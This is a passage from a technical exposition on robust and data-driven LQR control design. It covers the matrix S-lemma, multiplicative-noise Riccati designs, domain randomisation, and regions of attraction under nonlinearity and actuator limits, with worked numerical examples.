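No point estimate appears in this inequality, but least squares is still there in the background. The residuals $\hat W$ of the least-squares fit are orthogonal to the recorded states and inputs. With $\Theta = [A\;\;B]$ and the excitation matrix $G$ from before, the inequality is therefore the same as

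$$(\Theta - \hat\Theta)\,G\,(\Theta - \hat\Theta)^\top \preceq \Phi - \hat W\hat W^\top .$$

The consistent plants form an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate. If the residuals exceed the noise limit, the set is empty, so either the assumed limit is too small or the plant isn't linear.

For the design, van Waarde and colleagues look for a gain $K$ and a single positive definite matrix $P$ such that

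$$P - (A+BK)\,P\,(A+BK)^\top \succ 0$$

for every consistent pair. This is again a quadratic inequality in $A$ and $B$. The problem is therefore to decide when one quadratic inequality implies another.

For ordinary vectors, a classical result called the S-lemma answers this. Let $f$ and $g$ be quadratic functions, and suppose that $g$ is positive somewhere. Then $f(x) \ge 0$ holds wherever $g(x) \ge 0$ if and only if there is a number $\alpha \ge 0$ with

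$$f(x) - \alpha\,g(x) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } x.$$

If such an $\alpha$ exists, $f$ is clearly non-negative wherever $g$ is. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, even when neither function is convex, so we can replace infinitely many checks with a search for one number, which is an LMI. Van Waarde and colleagues prove a version for quadratic functions of matrices, the matrix S-lemma, and use it to compute $P$ and $K$ by semidefinite programming. The ellipsoids that Treven and colleagues constructed while controlling an unstable plant have the same quadratic form, so the same reasoning applies.

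In the four-step example, suppose the engineer knows that the noise never exceeds 0.1 per step, so its total energy is at most 0.04. The least-squares residuals account for 0.01 of that. The gains that stabilise every plant in the resulting ellipse run from −1.73 to −0.114. Gains between −2.1 and −0.1 stabilise the true plant, so four noisy samples are enough to identify most of the safe range. The certainty-equivalent gain of −0.026, which failed on the true plant, lies outside the identified range.

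### What "non-conservative" covers

The matrix S-lemma gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so if the LMI has no solution, no single gain and $P$ work for every model in the consistent set. Infeasibility in the method of Dean and colleagues is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the looseness of the small-gain bound. The earlier data-based LMIs for noisy data also gave only sufficient conditions. They had unknowns for every recorded step, so with four states and 10,000 samples, the weights alone add 40,000 unknowns. The size of the new LMI does not depend on the length of the recording.

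The method can still be too cautious for two reasons. First, it would miss a gain that stabilises every consistent plant without a common $P$. Second, the noise bound may be loose, which is often the larger problem. Suppose the engineer knows only that each noise sample lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives an energy limit of $0.01\,T$ over $T$ steps. If the noise is uniform over that range, its energy is only about $0.0033\,T$, and the right-hand side of the ellipsoid inequality grows like $0.0067\,T$. In a stable experiment $G$ also grows in proportion to $T$, so the ellipsoid stops shrinking. In a direction where the data have variance 1, its half-width stays near 0.08 however long the recording is, whereas the statistical error of the estimate falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

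Van Waarde and colleagues also allow a bound on the noise's sample covariance, which can be much tighter if the engineer has good grounds for it. Knowing that the noise enters only some of the states also helps, and the engineer can include this in the same inequality.

### Noisy outputs and known noise statistics

In many plants, the sensors give noisy measurements of only some of the states. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (Modares, Charalambous and Modares, 2026) extends the robust approach to this case by replacing the state with a list of recent inputs and outputs, which contains enough information to control the plant.

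This substitution introduces bias, because the recent outputs contain measurement noise and some of the same noise samples appear in the error term of the new model. Averaging over more data does not remove the bias. The remedy is an instrument, as in the identification method for noisy outputs described earlier. Here it consists of the inputs, together with outputs old enough to share no noise with the error term. Multiplying the data equation by the instrument and averaging over $T$ steps makes the noise contribution shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. The researchers also analyse a version that bounds the noise along the whole trajectory without averaging. Its uncertainty does not shrink relative to the signal, much like that of the energy bound above.

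Solving the resulting LMI gives a gain that stabilises the plant with a chosen probability, and an upper bound on its cost. A refinement step narrows the uncertainty by discarding noise sequences for which no linear model fits the data, and by combining the data with prior knowledge of the plant.

They tested this on the reactor model that De Persis and Tesi had used, now with two noisy outputs. An ideal LQG controller that knows the model exactly has an average cost of 0.230. Over 30 trials the other controllers cost:

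| Samples | Robust LMI | With refinement | Liu and colleagues, light regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.361 | 0.275 | 0.287 |
| 400 | 0.342 | 0.253 | 0.264 |

The last column shows an earlier data-based LQG method that handles noise through a regularisation penalty whose strength the user has to tune. It failed to stabilise the reactor in 22% of trials, while both LMI designs stabilised it in every trial. The earlier method's costs average only the trials in which it succeeded, and it also had access to the full state while collecting data. Modares and colleagues report that stronger regularisation made this method unstable in every trial, yet they also give an average cost for that setting, so this part of the comparison is hard to interpret.

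The refined method also had advantages. The researchers assumed the noise covariances were known and gave the design a prior for the plant's matrices with 30% relative uncertainty, centred on the true values. A real engineer's prior would usually be centred elsewhere. Collecting the data also required a feedback gain that already stabilised the reactor.

The confidence level proved useful for tuning the design. With 30 samples, the designs stabilised the reactor in 89 of 100 trials at 80% confidence, 96 at 90%, and all 100 at 95%. At a lower confidence level, the design protects against a smaller set of plausible noise. The observed success rate was above the guaranteed rate at all three levels.

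### Learning the size of the error from similar plants

A manufacturer who builds many versions of a machine can also estimate the model error by checking how far off predictions were for earlier versions. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the true value with a guaranteed probability.

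Each design has parameters $\theta$, such as the dimensions of a wing, and its own matrices $C = [A\;\;B]$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record trajectories from a number of designs, each running under a stabilising gain, and estimate the matrices of each.
2. Use some of the designs to train a predictor $f(\theta)$ of the matrices.
3. On the remaining designs, the calibration set, compute the prediction errors $\|f(\theta) - C\|$ in spectral norm.
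4. Take a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors. For a new design, the set of plausible plants is the ball of radius $\hat q$ around the prediction.

With 99 calibration designs and a target of 95%, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest error. With fewer than 19 designs no finite radius will do. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, only that the new design is exchangeable with the calibration designs, meaning roughly that it comes from the same population. (In practice the calibration matrices are themselves estimates, which calls for an additional correction.)

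Patel and colleagues then search for the gain with the lowest worst-case cost among those that stabilise every model in the ball. If the ball contains the true plant, the extra cost compared with the optimal gain is bounded, and the bound grows with the size of the ball. They report better average performance on several engineering systems than other robust designs, including LQR with multiplicative noise, the subject of the next section.

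The 95% is a rate across the population of designs, and the chance that a particular wing is inside its ball may be higher or lower. If certain shapes are much harder to predict, most of the misses may fall on those shapes. A one-off plant has no calibration set, so the engineer has to rely on that plant's own data.

### Comparing the requirements

The methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to know beforehand.

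| Method | Required knowledge | Plausible plants | Main source of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Bounds on the errors in $A$ and $B$, from theory or the bootstrap | Ball around each estimate | Ignores the error's direction and the fact that it is constant |
| van Waarde and colleagues | A hard limit on the noise | Every plant consistent with the data | Loose noise limits; one $P$ for all plants |
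| Modares and colleagues | Noise covariances and a prior for the plant | Plants consistent with likely noise | Extra margin for noise that affects both state and error |
| Patel and colleagues | Data from many similar plants | Ball around a prediction | Radius set by the hardest designs to predict |

If the problem is infeasible, the engineer should first check whether the error bounds are looser than necessary, since the ellipsoid for a data set may admit a gain when a ball does not. If the bounds are already tight, the engineer needs more data from the plant. Shrinking them just to obtain a gain could leave the real plant outside the bounds, where the guarantee does not apply.

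## Adding multiplicative noise to the Riccati equation

The robust designs of the previous section replace the Riccati equation with a search over matrix inequalities. Another approach keeps the Riccati equation but makes the model random. The designer treats $A$ and $B$ as if they varied randomly around their estimates from step to step, by about as much as the estimates might be wrong, and computes the optimal gain for that plant. Control engineers call this variation multiplicative noise because it multiplies the state and the input.

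The matrices of some plants do fluctuate like this. Coppens and Patrinos (2022), in *Provably stable learning control of linear dynamics with multiplicative noise*, mention vibrations and aerodynamic influences among the causes. When the model is learned, though, the true matrices are usually constant but unknown. Most of the method's weaknesses come from treating these constant matrices as if they fluctuated.

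### How the noise enters the equation

Additive noise leaves the LQR gain unchanged because it adds the same amount to the expected future cost $x^\top P x$ whatever the input is. The effect of multiplicative noise depends on the input. Let the plant be

$$x(t+1) = \Big(A + \sum_i \gamma_i(t)A_i\Big)x(t) + \Big(B + \sum_j \delta_j(t)B_j\Big)u(t) + w(t),$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_j$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variances $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, drawn afresh at every step. The matrices $A_i$ and $B_j$ describe which entries vary together. Averaging the future cost over this noise leaves two extra terms:

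$$x^\top\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i A_i^\top P A_i\Big)x \;+\; u^\top\Big(\sum_j \beta_j B_j^\top P B_j\Big)u .$$

The first acts like an additional state cost and the second like an additional input cost. Minimising over $u$ as before gives the generalised Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top P A + \sum_i \alpha_i A_i^\top P A_i - A^\top P B\,S^{-1}B^\top P A,$$

$$S = R + B^\top P B + \sum_j \beta_j B_j^\top P B_j, \qquad K = -S^{-1}B^\top P A .$$

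One can solve it by starting from $P = Q$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, just as for the ordinary equation.

Noise on $A$ tends to increase the magnitude of the gain, and noise on $B$ tends to reduce it. For the one-state plant with $a = 1.1$, $b = 1$ and $q = 1$, the ordinary gain is −0.703. A variance of 0.25 on $a$ changes it to −0.784, while a variance of 1 on $b$ changes it to −0.476. The gain designed with noise on $b$ tolerates an input up to 4.4 times as strong as modelled, compared with 3.0 times for the ordinary gain. But it requires the input to keep at least 21% of its modelled strength, while the ordinary gain requires only 14%. Designing with noise on $B$ can therefore make the controller less robust to some errors in $B$ itself.

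### Mean-square stability

Stability now has to take the random matrices into account. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise*, call a closed loop mean-square stable if, without additive noise, $\mathbb{E}[x(t)x(t)^\top]$ goes to zero from every starting state. (With additive noise, the same condition keeps this second moment bounded.) Writing $X(t)$ for the second moment and $L = A + BK$ for the average closed loop, we get

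$$X(t+1) = L X(t) L^\top + \sum_i \alpha_i A_i X(t) A_i^\top + \sum_j \beta_j B_jK X(t) K^\top B_j^\top .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the entries of $X$, so an engineer can write it as one large matrix acting on those entries and check that the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The noise terms are non-negative, so mean-square stability implies that $L$ is stable. A gain from the generalised Riccati equation therefore always stabilises the estimated model.

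In the scalar case with variance $s^2$ on $a$ and none on $b$, the condition is simply

$$(a+K)^2 + s^2 < 1 .$$

Now take the low-effort design, with the model $a = 1.1$ and a state cost near zero. The generalised Riccati equation is $P = (a^2+s^2)P - a^2P^2/(1+P)$, and dividing by $P$ leads directly to the gain:

$$K = -\frac{a^2 - 1 + s^2}{a} = -\frac{0.21 + s^2}{1.1}.$$

Without noise the gain is −0.191, as before, which does not stabilize the plant if the true $a$ is 1.2. With $s = 0.1$ the gain is −0.2, which puts that plant exactly at the stability boundary, since $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$. With $s = 0.2$ the gain is −0.227, and the closed loop is stable with a coefficient of 0.973.

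The gain depends on the noise through $s^2$, so a small $s$ has hardly any effect. The loop remains stable until the true $a$ exceeds the model's value by $(0.1 + s^2)/1.1$. If the designer sets $s$ equal to the error they want to guard against, this margin is too small for every error between 0.1 and 1. For example, $s = 0.3$ gives a gain of −0.273, and the state of a plant with $a = 1.4$ then grows by 13% per step.

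Noise on $b$ alone doesn't help here. When the state cost is near zero, the extra input cost and the resulting increase in $P$ cancel exactly, so the gain stays at −0.191 until the equation no longer has a solution.

### The uncertainty threshold

Too much multiplicative noise makes mean-square stability impossible. *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1976) showed with a scalar example that the infinite-horizon problem has no solution once the parameter uncertainty passes a certain level.

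With noise on $a$ alone, the best a controller can do for the mean square is cancel the average growth with $K = -a$. That leaves $x(t+1) = \gamma(t)x(t)$, so the variance on $a$ must be below 1, however large $a$ itself is. Noise on $b$ is harder to deal with because a stronger input also injects more of it. If $b$ has mean 1 and variance $s_b^2$, the mean square is multiplied at each step by

$$(a+K)^2 + s_b^2K^2 .$$

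The minimum is at $K = -a/(1+s_b^2)$, where the factor equals $a^2s_b^2/(1+s_b^2)$. For $a > 1$ this is below 1 only if

$$s_b^2 < \frac{1}{a^2-1},$$

which is about 4.8 for $a = 1.1$. For $a = 2$ the limit is only 0.33, so fast-growing plants leave much less room for uncertainty about the actuator.

*Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) reproduces the 1976 result numerically for $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$. It works backwards over 50 steps with variances of up to 5.76 on $b$ or 1.21 on $a$, and the cost diverges when the variance is too large. A third set of runs has noise on both, with a variance of 0.64 on $b$. By the formulas above, the limit on the variance of $a$ is then 0.53, about half the limit when $b$ is known.

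Beyond the threshold, the generalised Riccati equation has no stabilising solution, and the iteration for $P$ grows without limit. Individual runs can still converge. Suppose $a$ has mean 1.1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.1, and the gain is −1.1. A typical run shrinks by about 42% per step, but the mean square grows by 21% per step because of rare runs with several large draws in a row. The lack of a solution shows only that this description of the uncertainty is too severe, and some gain may still stabilise the real plant, whose coefficients don't fluctuate.

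### From fluctuating to fixed errors

The opposite question matters more for safety: does a gain that is stable under fluctuations also tolerate a permanent error? For a fixed error $\mu$ and a closed-loop coefficient $c$ on the model, the squared state is multiplied at each step by

$$(c+\mu)^2 = c^2 + 2c\mu + \mu^2 .$$

With zero-mean noise of standard deviation $\mu$ instead, the middle term, $2c\mu$, averages out and the factor is $c^2 + \mu^2$. At $c = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the fluctuating plant has a factor of 0.82, well below 1, but the plant with the permanent error has a factor of 1. The missing term is 0.18, eighteen times as large as the noise term $\mu^2$. The fluctuations lower the factor half the time, whereas the permanent error raises it at every step.

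Gravell and colleagues derive guarantees that account for the cross term. In the scalar case, mean-square stability with variance $s^2$ guarantees stability for any fixed error of size up to $\sqrt{c^2+s^2} - |c|$. This bound is valid but conservative. For the gain of −0.2 with $s = 0.1$, it covers errors up to 0.006, although the true margin is 0.1. One of their two approaches for systems with several states computes $P$ from the generalised Lyapunov equation (the ordinary one with the noise terms added) and checks how large the errors can be before the cross terms exceed the slack in that equation.

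The other makes the design problem harder on purpose. For one uncertain direction $A_1$ and a desired margin $\eta$, the designer multiplies $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{1+\eta}$ and sets the noise variance to $\eta(1+\eta)$. If the resulting gain is mean-square stable for this inflated system, then the ordinary closed loop $L + \mu A_1$ is stable for every fixed $|\mu| < \eta$. The proof uses the inequality

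$$\eta\,(L^\top P A_1 + A_1^\top P L) \preceq \eta\,L^\top P L + \eta\,A_1^\top P A_1 ,$$

so the inflation of $A$ and $B$ supplies the first term on the right and the additional noise variance supplies the second.

On the low-effort plant with $\eta = 0.1$, this gives a gain of −0.364, which is almost the true worst-case optimum of −0.367 from the previous section, and requires solving only one Riccati equation. However, because the noise variance must stay below the threshold of 1, the method can certify errors of at most 0.618 on this plant, while the gain −1.1 tolerates any error below 1.

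Gravell and colleagues tested both approaches on a model of an inverted pendulum, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The true mass constant was 10, but the model used 5, as might happen when a robot arm picks up a heavy load. The algorithms searched for the largest margin they could guarantee.

| Design | Gain on angle | Gain on angular velocity | Spectral radius, model | Spectral radius, true plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
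| Certainty equivalence | −9.1 | −4.2 | 0.833 | 1.019 |
| Lyapunov check | −103.9 | −19.9 | 0.060 | 0.222 |
| Inflated system | −104.5 | −19.9 | 0.020 | 0.225 |

The pendulum falls under the certainty-equivalent gain but stays up under the other two. The uncertain matrix entry was off by 0.5, which is well within both of their guarantees. The first guarantee covers increases of up to 7.0, and the second covers errors of up to 4.0.

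The large gains protect only against the error that the designer described. On the model, the certainty-equivalent loop stays stable until the actuator is 5.3 times as strong as assumed, but the loop from the Lyapunov check becomes unstable at 1.35 times. The design treated $B$ as exact, so it did not limit the gains to allow for error in $B$. An engineer who is unsure about the actuator has to include noise on $B$ as well, and would probably do better to set the margin from the data than to make it as large as possible.

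Coppens and Patrinos use a related theorem about switching. Suppose that at every step the closed loop is one of $r$ matrices, each equally likely. If the mean square shrinks by more than a factor of $r$ per step, the state converges for every possible sequence of matrices, including one that repeats the worst matrix forever. This holds because any particular sequence of $t$ steps has probability $r^{-t}$, so its squared state is at most $r^t$ times the mean square. Ordinary mean-square stability requires much less. If $a$ is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.2 at each step, the nominal gain of −0.191 shrinks the mean square by 16% per step, but it fails on a plant where $a$ is always 1.2. With two matrices, the theorem requires the mean square to shrink by more than half per step.

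### Setting the noise from data

The variances $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ can come directly from the identification step, since statistical estimates have covariances. In *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, Gravell and Summers (2020) use a bootstrap that draws its noise from the fit's residuals, then compute separate covariances for the resulting errors in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. The eigenvectors of these covariances become the directions $A_i$ and $B_j$, and the eigenvalues become the variances, so poorly measured coefficients receive more noise than well-measured ones.

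Early in an experiment, the covariances may exceed the uncertainty threshold, so the algorithm scales them down by bisection until the generalised Riccati equation has a solution. This always yields a gain if the estimated model is stabilisable, but it reduces the assumed uncertainty when the data are poorest. A robust design would be infeasible at this point. It seems wise to log the scaling factor and treat any value below 1 as a warning.

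They tested the method on a scalar plant with $a = b = 1$, unit noise, a state cost of 1 and no input cost. They simulated 100,000 records of 200 steps and gave both designs the same data. The noise-based gain had a much lower average cost, and the difference was largest in the worst runs. At the 99.9th percentile, its cost was orders of magnitude lower until about step 80, at the 99th until step 40 and at the 95th until step 20. After that, the estimates were good enough that the two designs hardly differed.

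The absence of an input cost probably explains much of this. The certainty-equivalent gain is then $-\hat a/\hat b$, which becomes very large when an unlucky record makes $\hat b$ small. With $\hat a = 1$ and $\hat b = 0.1$, the gain is −10 and the true plant has a closed-loop coefficient of −9. Noise on $b$ with standard deviation 0.3 changes the gain to $-\hat a\hat b/(\hat b^2 + 0.09) = -1$, which happens to be optimal for the true plant. The noise helped here by making the controller less forceful, whereas the low-effort example called for a more forceful one. Gravell and Summers caution against generalising from a single plant. In preliminary tests with more states, the benefit was unclear for some systems, especially early on.

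*Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2022) extends the method to plants where the controller receives only noisy outputs. It leaves performance guarantees for a finite amount of data to future work.

If the plant itself fluctuates, the engineer has to learn the size of the real noise. Coppens and Patrinos do this by least squares on the second moments of the state and input, which are all that a quadratic cost depends on. They build a confidence set for the noise's second moment and minimise the worst expected cost over that set. The resulting gain is mean-square stable with high probability, and it approaches the optimal gain at a rate inversely proportional to the number of samples. Their guarantee accounts for errors in estimating how much the plant varies, which the bootstrap method doesn't address.

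### Designing over sampled models

Roboticists more often draw a set of plausible models and keep each one fixed for a whole simulation. They call this domain randomisation, and they apply it to neural-network policies as well as to linear gains. For LQR the objective is the average cost over a distribution of models:

$$J_{\mathrm{DR}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{(A,B)}\,J(K;A,B).$$

Because each model stays fixed, the errors no longer average out over time. If the models that a gain fails to stabilise have positive probability, its average cost is infinite. The distribution must therefore be bounded, since with a Gaussian distribution for $a$, every gain would have infinite average cost.

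The low-effort plant shows how this differs from multiplicative noise. Suppose $a$ is uniformly distributed between 1.0 and 1.2, which is a standard deviation of 0.058. Multiplicative noise of that size gives a gain of −0.194, which is unstable at $a = 1.2$. Minimising the average cost over the same range gives −0.267, which is stable throughout. Here are the costs of the main designs in units of $\sigma^2$, for comparison with the earlier table of robust gains:

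| Design | Gain $K$ | $a = 1.0$ | $a = 1.1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative noise, $s = 0.1$ | −0.200 | 0.11 | 0.21 | infinite |
| Multiplicative noise, $s = 0.2$ | −0.227 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Average over fixed models | −0.267 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Inflated system, $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.364 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues analyze how much data this approach needs. They sample models uniformly from the confidence ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate, and prove that with $N$ experiments the excess cost falls as $1/N$. The leading term matches that of certainty equivalence up to a constant factor. They also improve the rate for robust control from $1/\sqrt N$ to $1/N$, though with a larger leading term.

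The theory is less favourable to domain randomisation when there is little data. The number of experiments needed before the bound applies grows as the eleventh power of $\|P\|$ for domain randomisation, compared with the tenth for certainty equivalence. The proof cannot rule out that a gain that performs well on average has a very high cost near the true plant. However, in simulations of the three-rack plant with 500 random seeds, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation improved faster than robust control as data accumulated.

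Unlike the ordinary LQR problem, the problem of minimising the average cost over several models has no Riccati equation, so the gain has to come from numerical optimisation. Fujinami and colleagues start from the certainty-equivalent gain and use gradient descent on this cost, leaving out any sampled model that the current gain does not stabilise. This keeps the gradient finite, but the models left out have no influence on the next step. Fujinami and colleagues have no proof that the method converges.

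Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, prove that policy gradient converges to the best gain for a fixed sample of models, provided that the models are similar enough. For the one-state plant with $q = 1$, their condition requires the models to differ by less than one ten-millionth. They also show how to find an initial gain that stabilises all the sampled models. Their method starts with a heavily discounted cost, which stays finite even for a poor gain, and raises the discount factor towards 1 as it improves the gain.

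Given such an initial gain, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, keep every sampled model stable throughout the optimisation. For each model $j$ they compute the cost matrix $P_j$ and the state covariance $\Sigma_j$ under the current gain. A target gain $\hat K$ then solves

$$\sum_j \left[(R + B_j^\top P_j B_j)\hat K + B_j^\top P_j A_j\right]\Sigma_j = 0 .$$

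Models close to instability have large $P_j$ and $\Sigma_j$, so they have more influence on the result. The algorithm moves only part of the way towards $\hat K$. A short enough step always keeps all the loops stable, because the spectral radius changes continuously with the gain and the number of models is finite. A test on a pendulum used 50 sampled models whose mass and length varied by up to 25%. The gain started near the edge of the stable region, moved first towards the interior, and then moved towards the optimum.

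All this assumes that one gain can stabilise every sampled model. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) replaces the constant gain with a policy that uses several past states, and gives examples where this makes it easier to stabilise different models together. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) studies the more common practice of drawing new models for each training episode, so that the gain doesn't depend on one fixed sample.

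A gain that stabilises 50 sampled models can still fail on others from the same distribution. The engineer can check this with little computation by drawing new models and calculating the closed-loop spectral radius for each. If the gain stabilises all of 300 new models, then with 95% confidence it fails on no more than about 1% of the distribution. This bound applies only to the distribution the designer chose. If the true plant has a delay or a nonlinearity that none of the sampled models contain, testing more of them will not show whether the gain stabilises the plant.

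## Linear designs on nonlinear plants

The designs so far assume a linear plant, so the model can be wrong only in the entries of $A$ and $B$. Most real plants are nonlinear, and an engineer who uses a linear gain on one also has to know how far the state can move from the equilibrium before the design stops working.

### What the linearisation proves

Write the plant as $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))$, with $x$ and $u$ measured as deviations from the equilibrium, so that $f(0,0) = 0$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the derivatives of $f$ at that point. Under the policy $u = Kx$ the closed loop is

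$$x(t+1) = L\,x(t) + r(x(t)), \qquad L = A + BK,$$

where the remainder $r$ contains everything the linear model leaves out. If $f$ is smooth, $r$ shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance from the equilibrium. Halving $x$ halves $Lx$ but cuts the bound on $r$ to a quarter.

Lyapunov's indirect method is a theorem that draws conclusions about the nonlinear loop from $L$ alone:

- If $\rho(L) < 1$, the equilibrium is locally stable. States that start close enough stay close and converge to it.
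- If $\rho(L) > 1$, the equilibrium is unstable. Some states move away from it however close they start.
- If $\rho(L) = 1$, the linearisation decides nothing.

The first part follows from the Lyapunov equation. On the linear loop, $V(x) = x^\top P x$ decreases by $x^\top M x$ per step. The remainder changes this decrease by terms of third order or higher in $x$, which are smaller than the quadratic term once $x$ is small enough.

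Linearisation cannot decide the boundary case. The scalar loops $x(t+1) = x - x^3$ and $x(t+1) = x + x^3$ both have $L = 1$, but small states converge to zero in the first and grow in the second. Convergence in the first is slower than exponential: a state of 0.1 takes about 5,000 steps to shrink to 0.01. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, cites the result that, in continuous time, nearby states converge exponentially if and only if all eigenvalues of the linearised loop have negative real parts.

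All three statements apply only to small deviations. For example, the loop $x(t+1) = 1.1x - x^3$ is unstable at zero, yet small nonzero states settle at about $\pm 0.32$ instead of diverging. In the stable case, the version of the theorem in Werner and Peherstorfer guarantees convergence from all states within some distance $\epsilon > 0$ of the equilibrium, but it does not give a value for $\epsilon$, which cannot be computed from a linear model, however accurate.

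### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the equilibrium. Add a cubic term to the one-state plant:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + x(t)^3 + u(t).$$

Under the low-effort gain of −0.191, each step multiplies the state by $0.909 + x^2$, so the state returns to zero only if it starts within $|x| < 0.30$. The more forceful gain of −0.703 extends this range to $|x| < 0.78$. If the cubic term were a million times stronger, the range for the low-effort gain would shrink to $|x| < 0.0003$, although $A$, $B$ and $K$ would be unchanged.

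Model error shrinks this region well before it makes the equilibrium unstable. If the true linear coefficient is 1.15, the low-effort gain recovers states up to 0.20, but if it is 1.19, the gain recovers states only up to 0.03. An engineer who checks only that the spectral radius is below 1 would miss this shrinkage.

With more than one state, the exact region is usually out of reach, but the Riccati solution $P$ gives a safe part of it. On the nonlinear loop,

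$$V(Lx + r) - V(x) = -x^\top M x + 2\,r^\top P L x + r^\top P r,$$

with $M = Q + K^\top R K$ for an LQR gain. The engineer bounds $r$, finds a neighbourhood of the equilibrium where the right-hand side is negative, and takes the largest level set $V(x) \le c$ that fits inside it. The neighbourhood alone is not enough, because a state could leave it on the next step even while $V$ falls. A state in the level set cannot leave, since that would require $V$ to rise.

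De Persis and Tesi provide a pendulum to try this on. It has a mass of 1 kg on a 1-metre arm, balances upright, and is sampled ten times a second:

$$x_1(t+1) = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.98\sin x_1 + 0.999\,x_2 + 0.1\,u,$$

where $x_1$ is the angle in radians, $x_2$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque. From five steps of data they computed the gain $K = [-12.39,\ -3.65]$, which gives the linearised loop eigenvalues of 0.90 and 0.73. The remainder affects only the velocity and is at most $0.163\,|x_1|^3$.

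This gain does not come from a Riccati equation, so we get $P$ from the Lyapunov equation. With $M = I$,

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 12.63 & 2.24 \\ 2.24 & 2.36 \end{bmatrix},$$

and $V$ falls whenever the angle is below 62°. The largest level set within that range has $c = 12.4$. It contains every angle up to 57° for a pendulum at rest, and every speed up to 2.3 radians per second for one passing through the upright position.

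The true region is probably larger, because the bound allows the remainder to have either sign and here its sign is favourable. Since $\sin x_1$ is smaller than $x_1$, gravity pulls the pendulum over less strongly than the linear model predicts.

Guo, De Persis and Tesi (2022), in *Data-driven stabilizer design and closed-loop analysis of general nonlinear systems*, do the same without knowing the plant's equations. They need a limit $L_i$ on how quickly the derivatives of each component of $f$ change. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs, the remainder then satisfies

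$$|r_i| \le \frac{\sqrt{n+m}\,L_i}{2}\,\|(x,u)\|^2 .$$

A computer then checks whether $V$ decreases throughout a given level set by searching for sums of squares, since a polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative.

One study compared a linear controller with a cubic one on a simulated pendulum. Simulating the true equations from a grid of starting states showed that the cubic controller had the larger region of attraction. But the region certified from data was much smaller for the cubic controller than for the linear one, which the researchers attribute to looser remainder bounds. Ranking two controllers by their certified regions can therefore put them in the wrong order. The certified region also changed with a scaling constant that has no effect on the set of plausible models, and the researchers could not explain how.

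### When the input runs out

Every actuator has a maximum. On a plant that is unstable without control, this limits the region of attraction even if the dynamics are exactly linear. Take

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad |u(t)| \le 1.$$

At $x = 10$ the state would grow by 1 in the next step, and the strongest possible input just cancels this growth. From 10.1, full input gives 10.11, then 10.121, and the gap above 10 keeps growing by 10% per step. No policy, linear or nonlinear, can bring the state back. Below 10, full input always shrinks the state. Every gain between −2.1 and −0.1, with the input clipped at its limits, therefore has the same region of attraction, $|x| < 10$.

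The general limit for this plant is $u_{\max}/(a-1)$, which is very sensitive to the growth factor $a$. If the true $a$ is 1.2 instead of 1.1, the controller cannot return states beyond 5 to the equilibrium. A constant disturbance of 0.5 that pushes the state away from the equilibrium also halves the range in that direction, because counteracting it takes half of the available input.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it eventually drives the state past 10 for good, and how soon depends on the size of the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and the low-effort gain, the state's standard deviation is 0.24, and the state practically never reaches 10. With noise twenty times larger, 10 is only about two standard deviations away.

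Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, gives the argument for any number of states. Along an unstable eigenvector, the state grows at a rate proportional to its size, while a limited input can counter at most a fixed amount of that growth, so the input cannot stop the growth once the state is far enough from equilibrium. The same argument applies to limits on how fast the input can change.

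Stein illustrates rate limits with a simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, the aircraft's pitch deviations doubled about every 0.12 seconds. The simulated aircraft followed small commands as the linear design predicted. Once a command was large enough to drive the control surfaces to their maximum speed, a slightly larger one was enough to make the aircraft diverge. Stein also discusses the crash of a JAS-39 Gripen prototype on landing in 1989. The official investigation was still open when Stein gave the lecture, but media reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the surfaces hit their rate limits.

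The pendulum's certified region of 57° assumed unlimited torque, and the gain can demand up to 12.8 newton-metres there. Suppose the motor delivers only 5. Gravity exerts $9.8\sin x_1$, so from rest beyond 31° the motor cannot push the pendulum straight back up. (It could still swing it down and around, but a linear gain will not plan that.) To stay clear of the limit, choose the level set so that $|Kx| \le 5$ everywhere in it:

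$$c \le \frac{u_{\max}^2}{K P^{-1} K^\top} = 1.89 .$$

This guarantees recovery from 22° at rest. The calculation is inconclusive between 22° and 31°, because the controller may saturate and $V$ may rise.

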